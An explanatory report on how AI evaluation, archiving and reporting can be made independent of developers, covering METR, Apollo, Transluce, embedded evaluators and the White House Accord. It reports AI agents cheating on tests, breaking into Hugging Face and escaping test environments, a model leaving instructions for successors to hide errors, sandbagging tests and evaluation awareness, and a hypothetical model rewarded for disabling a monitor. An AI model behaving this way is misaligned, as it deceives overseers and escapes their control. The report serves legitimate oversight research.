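# Keeping AI Evaluation, Its Archives and Its Public Reporting Separate from Developers

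## What is to be separated, and from whom

AI evaluation is the planned testing of an artificial intelligence model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Testers ask the model questions or give it a job in a simulated setting, then score the result by a stated method. Some tests measure capability, for instance at hacking or in biology. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and others examine the safety procedures of the company behind the model, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model, postpone it or make it refuse certain requests. People outside the companies have few other ways to judge how dangerous a model is.

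Developers, the companies that train the models, run many of these tests themselves. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that even when outsiders do the testing, developers largely control who the testers are, what they assess, who pays them, what becomes public and how the results are to be read. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that a company has a conflict of interest whenever it designs, runs or interprets a test of its own product. But they also note that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector, which is a drawback of moving the work elsewhere.

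The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments into the real systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that both companies had promised to let outside experts work on their premises. In late September, the two companies and four other firms signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and "independent" could mean several things.

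### Three jobs

Running evaluations is only one of the jobs at issue. It involves building the test, putting the model through it and interpreting the score. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that these steps overlap, because a person who interprets a result often needs to know in detail how the test was built.

Somebody also has to keep an archive. A useful one would hold the models themselves, stored as weights (the numbers that training produces), along with the tests, the scoring rules and all the models' responses. Without it, nobody can say with much confidence whether this year's model is better or more dangerous than one from three years ago.

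The remaining job is publishing, which means deciding what the public learns, when, and in what words. A developer can give up one of these jobs and keep the others. For example, it may let outsiders run every test but keep the only copy of the model and final approval of the report.

### The outsiders

The best-known evaluators began as non-profits. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research (2026) tests whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developers' intentions. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public mission, and it now has investors and a product arm. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory whose researchers found that models behave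 slightly differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. Krywko describes this as another difficulty for auditors in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Other bodies keep benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, whose designers meant them to be easy for people and hard for machines.

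The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI with finding two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and combining them into an attack that worked about half the time.

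Commercial firms have also entered the field. The consulting company Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI, an AI company with its own evaluation laboratory, announced a partnership with CAISI's predecessor to develop tests.

### One model, from training to retirement

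A hypothetical company trains a model called Heron over several months and periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint. For a tester, the checkpoints from the fourth and twelfth weeks are different models, with different skills and possibly different undesirable behaviors.

At this stage the company controls all three jobs. Its staff test the checkpoints, its machines store them, and it doesn't have to publish anything. An outsider sees an early checkpoint only if the company agrees. OpenAI, for example, said in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Since November 2026 it has also let four organisations work inside the company, according to its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

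As release approaches, Heron's company picks some evaluators, sends them a contract and gives them access. It chooses both the day they may start and the release date, so it decides how long they have to test. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints that developers leave evaluators too little time for a confident assessment.

The company also decides which version the evaluators get, and the choice can matter. OpenAI ran some of its own safety tests on near-final versions of o1 rather than the released one. In CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the later changes were too minor to require new tests, but conceded that the company could have explained the difference more clearly. He may well be right, but an outsider could confirm it only by testing both versions.

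The harness, which some researchers call scaffolding, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model that fails a programming task when it can only write text may pass once the harness lets it run its code and read the error messages. Two testers with the same checkpoint but different harnesses can therefore accurately report different abilities. According to METR (2026), when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. This was generous by the standards of the field, but OpenAI still decided what to supply.

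On release day the company publishes Heron's system card. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* defines system cards as reports, published alongside models, that explain how a model was tested, what its limitations are and where it could cause problems. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 has sections on biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, the model's ability to improve AI systems, and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides how much of the outsiders' work to include. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outsiders' findings "where possible and relevant". In 2025 Tom's Guide noted that some developers had published such reports months after launch or not at all.

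Evaluators may publish their own reports, but usually on terms that the developer helped set. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, including that a developer should have time to fix findings before publication. This delay is ordinary good practice for a security hole. It is harder to defend for a finding that bears on whether the model should go on sale at all, because the model may already be on sale when the finding is published.

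Once Heron is on the market, the developer has less control over testing, because benchmark keepers, academics and customers can all test it and publish what they like. But they are still testing a service that runs on the company's computers, and the company can change it, so some published scores describe versions of Heron that customers can no longer use. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model needs a fresh review whenever the developer deploys an update.

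Eventually the company retires Heron. Companies usually retire models to save money. Anthropic explained in The Decoder that operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of models on offer. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. That creates an archive, but the developer holds it, and preservation does not give outside researchers any right to run the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retirement. If Heron's company had released the weights for download, researchers could have kept their own copies, which the European Open Source AI Index recommends as a safeguard for repeating past work.

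An evaluator may need to run a retired model again to compare it fairly with newer ones. Suppose the evaluator discovers that the answer key was wrong for a tenth of its old questions. Newer models have taken the corrected test but Heron has not, so their scores are no longer comparable. The remedy is a retrospective run, which tests the old model again under a fixed or corrected method so that the results can be compared. (Weather services do something similar with reforecasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with today's weather model.) A retrospective run requires the weights, a computer able to run them, the test, the harness and the owner's consent. Today the developer of a closed model controls at least the weights and the consent.

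### When the score depends on the scorer

Saved outputs can sometimes partly substitute for a saved model, as METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

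METR scored the same data in three ways. When it counted every cheating attempt as a failure, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted the attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR could make this comparison because it had a record of what the model had done in each attempt. A reader who saw only the first figure could not have known how much it depended on the scoring rule.

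METR concluded that none of the three was a robust measurement, which makes its report a fair example of calibration. Strictly, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. More loosely, a claim is calibrated if it is no stronger than the evidence for it. A headline announcing "11.3 hours" would have quoted METR accurately but been badly calibrated. METR did judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest danger level for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it.

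### Four kinds of independence

So was METR independent of OpenAI? It depends on which kind of independence one has in mind, and there are at least four.

Organisational independence means that the evaluator is a separate body that the developer neither owns nor directs. Financial independence means that the evaluator's income does not depend on the company it examines. Operational independence means that the evaluator can run and repeat tests without anyone else's permission or equipment. Editorial independence means that the evaluator controls what its report says and whether it is published. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats free judgement and the ability to repeat tests as separate conditions, both necessary.

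METR does well on organisational and financial independence. It is a separate organisation and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It was less independent operationally, because it depended on OpenAI for access to the model. Its editorial independence was weaker still, at least in law. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI required review and approval of the post, and OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR reports an informal understanding that the review covered only confidentiality and intellectual property, and says that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. It also warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

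Accenture's position at Anthropic is nearly the reverse. Anthropic pays for the work directly and the two companies already run a joint business group, so Accenture is not financially independent of Anthropic. Yet Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Krywko reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed letting them publish their findings, with sensitive material redacted but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If Anthropic keeps to this, Accenture will have more editorial freedom on paper than METR had in June, but it will also have other business with Anthropic to protect.

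The same evaluator's independence from developers can also vary between projects. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, a study of AI agents inside four developers, METR let the companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but gave them no editorial control.

### Five views, five questions

People who accept most of this still disagree about who should hold the three jobs. Their positions fall roughly into five.

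- Developers should go on leading evaluation and invite outsiders to check it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment in this spirit, as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about safety.
- Evaluators should work inside the developer throughout training. Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.
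- The law should require audits by qualified or licensed auditors. Illinois has passed such a requirement for large developers, with effect from 2028, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records.
- Researchers should test from outside and ask nobody's permission, using products on sale and models whose weights anyone can download.
- A public agency should run the tests, keep the archive and publish the results, much as public bodies now forecast the weather and government budgets.

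The choice between them depends largely on five questions. Does a developer's control over access and release dates distort what evaluators find? Can an evaluator take money from the company it examines and still report candidly? Can anyone outside the developer still run a model after the developer retires it? Are published results complete, and are their claims calibrated? Can an evaluator that answers to a government be independent of it? Governments already pay for some of this work, and UK AISI is among METR's funders.

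## The case for developer-led evaluation with invited outsiders

Developer-led evaluation is the closest of the five views to current practice. Its supporters think the company that trains a model should run the main tests and decide how to respond to the results, inviting outsiders where they can add something. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, made the case at length in an August 2025 report on third-party assessments. OpenAI published its own version that November, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) added a more technical argument the following May. These arguments all come from interested parties, but some of them are good.

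According to the Forum, a developer typically assesses a model in two stages. Its staff first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and the staff judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can help at either stage, but the Forum insists that they complement the company's own safety work and governance and cannot replace them.

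### Why the developer should lead

The simplest argument is that internal teams know the system best. People who spent months training a model know where it behaved oddly and which safeguards they added late, while an outsider has to learn this from documents. Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff retrained it themselves to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and skill for experiments on this scale, so it asked outsiders to review the work instead of repeating it.

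Knowledge and equipment are good reasons to involve the developer but weaker reasons to put it in charge, because a developer can share what it knows, as OpenAI has begun to do more fully in its November 2026 pilot with embedded evaluators. Familiarity with a model also doesn't prevent mistakes in testing it. The Frontier Model Forum itself observes that when outsiders repeat a developer's tests, they often find subtle but important problems. For example, the original team may have made errors running the test or failed to notice that a slight change of wording alters the model's answers.

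OpenAI's May 2026 argument is about elicitation, the skill of getting a model to perform at its best. A tester who does this badly can make a dangerous model look harmless. On OpenAI's own simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as a long task goes on. When UK AISI raised the limit on how much text models could process in its hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that an avoidable underestimate of this kind is a measurement error. It now gives evaluators guidance on getting the most out of its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent.

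This seems right about testing, but it doesn't establish that developers should lead it. Two of OpenAI's best examples are the work of outsiders, and they show that outsiders with good access can do expert work. UK AISI's experts used Codex to build a custom harness that kept a method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards in place from one exchange to the next, and the method worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. METR checked GPT-5.4's successes for cheating and cut its estimate of the model's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. It later made the same check on GPT-5.6 Sol.

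Elicitation also requires a motive. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can oblige a company to add safeguards or delay a release, so the company whose staff are best equipped to obtain that score has a reason not to want it. OpenAI partly concedes this when it describes outside assessment as a protection against self-confirmation. A later section considers whether the conflict distorts results in practice.

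The remaining argument is that evaluation can involve secrets that would be dangerous if they leaked. Evaluators sometimes work with a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, however harmful, and would be useful to criminals. A detailed account of how a safeguard works may also help an attacker defeat it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that developers disclose only the minimum necessary, protect training data and weights, and require evaluators to show that they can keep material secure before they receive it.

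OpenAI's contracts restrict much more than dangerous material. Under the excerpts it has published, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement are confidential, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. Another excerpt lifts the duty of confidentiality for non-commercial research on versions that OpenAI has already made generally available. The restrictions are therefore tightest before release, when a finding could still change the decision to release. OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The need for secrecy can justify the confidentiality check, but checking accuracy doesn't seem to require a veto, since OpenAI can publicly dispute a finding it thinks is wrong.

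### What the outsiders receive and produce

OpenAI calls an evaluation independent when outsiders apply their own methods and reach their own conclusion about a capability or risk. Outside evaluators examined GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and some of its own results. Evaluators working on biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The evaluators produced scores and reports, including METR's time horizon and results on a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

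Seeing a model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets its score. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by leading it to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove the capability or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which is reassuring. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason for caution, as OpenAI acknowledges.

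The Frontier Model Forum groups this kind of work with adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to break a model's safeguards. These testers need a version with the safeguards switched on, a list of known weaknesses and the developer's rules about permitted content. They produce working attacks or evidence that their attempts failed. Failed attempts are less informative because they depend so much on the testers' skill. The Forum warns that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many more people are trying to find them.

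Outsiders can also review the developer's method. For gpt-oss, they spent several weeks examining records of the model's test runs and details of how OpenAI had retrained it. Some of their recommendations led OpenAI to change the final procedure. OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is good practice because readers can judge the reasons for themselves.

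The Forum calls this category confirmation and defines it more broadly. Reviewers may rerun selected tests, which requires a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. They may ask whether a test measures the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for example, might measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. Or they may follow the developer's reasoning from its results to its claim that the model is safe, looking for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none. A reviewer who works only from documents, however, learns how the safeguards are supposed to work but may not discover how they work in practice.

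OpenAI also invited a panel of subject experts to try helpful-only models on biological scenarios the experts had devised, as part of its assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In surveys, the experts rated how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, and OpenAI's staff used these judgements in their assessment. The experts' knowledge is valuable, but their scores for novices are informed guesses. A trial in which novices attempted the work would give better evidence, though it would be much slower and more expensive.

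These arrangements give outsiders very different amounts of influence. An independent evaluator can contradict the developer's conclusion, a reviewer can criticise how the developer reached it, and an expert on a panel supplies material for a conclusion someone else writes. "External testing" in a system card could mean any of these, so readers need to check which.

### The White House Accord

The developer also leads under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and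 chemical threats, and to ensure that the models don't hack other systems. An internal team must check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The external auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". On a literal reading, an auditor could confirm that a company's alarm for hacking attempts goes off when it should, without testing how well the model can hack or asking whether the alarm is adequate protection. A company could invite a broader examination, but the text doesn't require one.

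The Accord is also voluntary. It imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and doesn't require companies to publish the audits, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The Accord does say that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

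There has been some progress since. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards for the controls they will examine. They can use that time to prepare, but it would be a problem if they helped design the controls and then assessed their own work.

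### Who chooses the evaluator, the question and the date

The main objection to developer-led evaluation is that the company chooses its own examiner, decides what to ask and sets the date. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the National Law Review lists most of the same gaps.

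Such an assessment can mislead even if nobody lies. Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model introduced earlier, hires a competent firm two weeks before launch to check whether its monitors detect hacking. The monitors do, and the firm writes an accurate, favourable report. The report doesn't cover biological weapons because the company didn't ask about them. Customers who read that Heron has passed an independent assessment may reasonably but wrongly assume that someone checked for biological weapons risks too.

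The Forum's advice on timing has a related weakness. It suggests that developers engage outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the developer's own tests largely determine how far away the model appears to be. If those tests underestimate Heron, its company will invite less scrutiny than the model needs.

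Supporters of developer-led evaluation reply that no better alternative exists yet. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for evaluating the most advanced models, which makes different evaluators' results hard to compare. Few organisations can do the work securely and well, and people who combine expertise in AI with expertise in biology or cybersecurity are rare. The quality of outside evaluators varies, so someone must select them carefully. A rule that forced developers to admit any applicant could give a helpful-only model to people unable to protect it.

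This is a fairly persuasive description of the field in 2025, and a serious argument against requiring every developer to undergo a full outside evaluation immediately. But it doesn't show that the developer should choose the evaluator. Even if only a handful of organisations are qualified, someone else could assign one of them to each model, or decide which risks they must examine.

Some of the missing standards don't depend on progress in the science of testing. Desai observes that auditors of finance, cybersecurity and privacy have spent decades developing rules on competence, independence and quality control. Companies could adopt such rules now. The rules could require an evaluator to disclose her business with the developer and state what she left out, though they wouldn't establish how to measure a model's skill at hacking. (A later section examines the separate difficulties that payment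 raises.)

So far, developers have concentrated on technical standards. OpenAI wants reports to state the claim under test, the version and harness, the budget, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. METR's different estimates for GPT-5.4 show why these would be real improvements, but the list doesn't require a report to state who chose the evaluator, which questions the developer declined to have tested, or how long before release the evaluator received the model. Under the Accord, the signatories are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Unless other people join those meetings, the companies alone will set the rules for their own evaluation. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

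## The case for evaluators embedded inside the developer

Companies have usually given outside evaluators only a final checkpoint of a model, shortly before release. Supporters of embedded evaluation think this is too late. They want outsiders to work inside the company while it trains a model and while its staff use it, and to see roughly what an employee doing the same work would see.

### What tests of a finished model miss

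Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limitations of testing the final checkpoint. First, a company's staff often use a model long before the public can. By the time of a test just before release, a misaligned model might already have started running without authorisation inside the company or tampered with the training of its successor. Second, the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model and how managers respond to alerts, and an evaluator can't learn this by questioning the model. Third, some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, which is known as evaluation awareness.

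Some of the best evidence about internal use comes from a developer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. A model that works for hours has more chances to do something nobody wants, so a short test will tend to understate the risk. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, makes a much larger claim. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, but this is a plaintiff's allegation and the number may not hold up at trial.

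Behaviour can also change during training. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. As this training continued, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions.

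Apollo Research's more ambitious argument, made in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), is that a scheming model must meet two conditions to get past its testers. It must do nothing plainly wrong when anyone could catch it, and its testers must understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other circumstances. If either condition fails, the testers can find robust evidence of its aims. A half-trained model may fail a condition that the finished model meets, because bad tendencies can surge during training and then disappear from view. Testers might therefore find evidence during training that they could no longer find afterward.

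This is plausible but unproven. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, and that some schemers might be undetectable at every stage. The argument from internal use is stronger because it rests on failures that have already happened.

### Why outsiders, and why so much access

OpenAI found several of these problems itself, but Apollo argues that outside evaluators would still help, because developers study their training runs mainly to fix faults in capability and usability, and their alignment teams already have too little time. If a finished model behaves well, the company has no commercial reason to look for a problem that is no longer visible. Even a diligent developer would struggle to convince others of its findings, because it can't publish the evidence. An independent evaluator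 could inspect that evidence and report only the conclusion.

Apollo also argues that an evaluator working with several developers could build expertise that none of them has a business reason to acquire. This would require most of them to take part. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it would benefit if they did.

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what she wants to find out. In the least intrusive arrangement, she sends a fixed set of tests to the developer, which runs them on its checkpoints and returns the responses. She learns more if she can query the checkpoints herself, because she can follow up on a strange answer. But both methods show only how the model behaves on her tests. To find out whether training rewarded bad behaviour, she has to examine the training material, including the example answers, the exercises and the rules for scoring them.

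Even the training material may not be enough for evaluators. If staff notice sinister passages in a model's written reasoning, they might respond by training it on nicer-looking examples. This may be sensible, but doing it often enough may teach the model to write innocent reasoning without changing its behaviour. Apollo therefore wants developers to log what they noticed during training and how they responded, and to show the log to evaluators. It admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much.

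Evaluation awareness is another reason to give evaluators deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that because of it, evaluators need white-box access, which lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

The obvious objection is that all this exposes some of the industry's most valuable secrets. In its July paper, Apollo Research divides them into two groups. Training data is valuable mostly in bulk, so an evaluator can study it on the developer's own machines while the developer limits how much data leaves them. An algorithmic trick may fit into a sentence or two, and no technical barrier can make a person forget it, so the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip factories handle comparable secrets, and suggests starting with old training runs or the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints.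 These answers seem reasonable, although an auditor can't use a client's revenue figures to build a competing product, as an evaluator might with an algorithmic trick.

Embedded work may also be easier to schedule. Tests of a final checkpoint delay the release, which gives the developer a reason to keep them short, but an assessment of training can take place while the model is still being trained.

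Embedding evaluators would not make evaluation exact, however. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to many agents working together, adds sources of variance to the result. Embedded evaluators would examine these systems and groups of agents, so their findings may be more relevant than a benchmark score but less precise.

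### The pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and pledged that Anthropic would give them employee-level access. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this pledge the same day. His wording was "employee-like access", which could mean a lot of access or only a little, because employees' access depends on their role and seniority.

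The people who expected to do the work soon tried to pin the promise down. The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. It already had a standard called AEF-1, which Stosz and others wrote in 2025 to set minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and METR had followed it in its *Frontier Risk Report*. On 18 September the Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR and Transluce. The signatories set five conditions:

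- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. A developer should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise to cover the main risks. They should encourage evaluators to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
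- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and developers should limit non-disclosure agreements accordingly. Evaluators should have prompt, unfiltered contact with the board. A developer may redact a report only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding would continue.
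- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They should be able to use the systems, data, tools and offices available to senior staff who assess similar risks, and to talk candidly with relevant employees one to one.

The last condition gives "employee-like" a usable definition. The independence condition allows an evaluator to accept the developer's money as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. The ban on other significant business is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's choice of Accenture, which a later section discusses. The signatories also say that embedded evaluation should complement public transparency and access for independent researchers, not replace them.

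### One claim, from statement to verdict

Evaluators with access still need to know what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes a design in which the developer makes specific claims about safety and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them, then reports publicly. It draws on established auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

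The following day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make before continuing to develop frontier models. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests revealed no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that somebody would notice if the model reasoned about it.

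Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, claims that training did not encourage subversion. This is too vague to test, so the company and the evaluator first agree that the claim covers twelve weeks of Heron's reinforcement learning. They also agree on what would count against it, such as any exercise in which Heron could disable a monitor and still earn full marks. The company then hands over its evidence, including the exercises, the scoring rules, and records of suspicious behaviour and how staff responded.

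The evaluator now tries to prove the claim wrong. She runs the same tests on the checkpoints from weeks four, eight and twelve and reads Heron's raw reasoning. In week four, the reasoning hardly mentions the monitor. In week eight, 5% of attempts include reasoning about how to avoid it. In week twelve, the reasoning doesn't mention it at all, so someone who tested only the final checkpoint would have found nothing.

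She asks for the training material from weeks four to eight, when the behaviour became more common. She finds a batch of programming exercises in which Heron received full marks even when it had switched off the software that recorded its actions. According to the company's log, an engineer noticed the odd reasoning in week nine. He added examples of better-looking reasoning but left the exercises unchanged.

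She concludes that the claim is false, because training rewarded Heron for disabling a control. She can't tell whether Heron has lost the habit or has only stopped writing about it, and her report should say so. The company may ask her to remove the details of the exercises, which a competitor could copy. Under terms like those Apollo later reached with OpenAI, it couldn't ask her to remove the verdict for being embarrassing, and she could explain how the missing details affect a reader's ability to check the verdict. If she had found no faulty exercises, she could have said only that she found none in the material she examined, which is still a narrower claim than the company's.

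This design gives a clear answer to a specific question, which is more than a system card usually offers. But a company could agree to test only the claims it expects to survive, and the evaluator would then have excellent access, but not to what most needs testing.

### The November agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo is using the design based on claims. METR has somewhat more freedom, since it may set its own priorities and adapt its searches and experiments as it goes, but only within one training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses on its own models. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer), will analyse training runs.

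The terms below come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research, and the statements by OpenAI and Apollo that Mowshowitz reproduces. UA.News adds some detail on Apollo's access. A contract may still include a term marked "None found".

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | None found | Six weeks from early December 2026 | None found |
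| Staff | Six | None found | Number not given; OpenAI must approve each person | Interpretability researchers; number not given |
| Scope | Four claims about subversion, in two stages | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a preliminary agreement for a further assessment of monitoring | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which it runs after a model's initial training | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs |
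| Access to records | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and training data, test results, records of interventions and flagged behaviour | Relevant checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records, all from the selected run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; raw reasoning; selected evaluations; many transcripts; safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
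| Access to people | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | None found | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | None found |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
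| Attestation of staff statements | Apollo may publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | None found | None found | None found |
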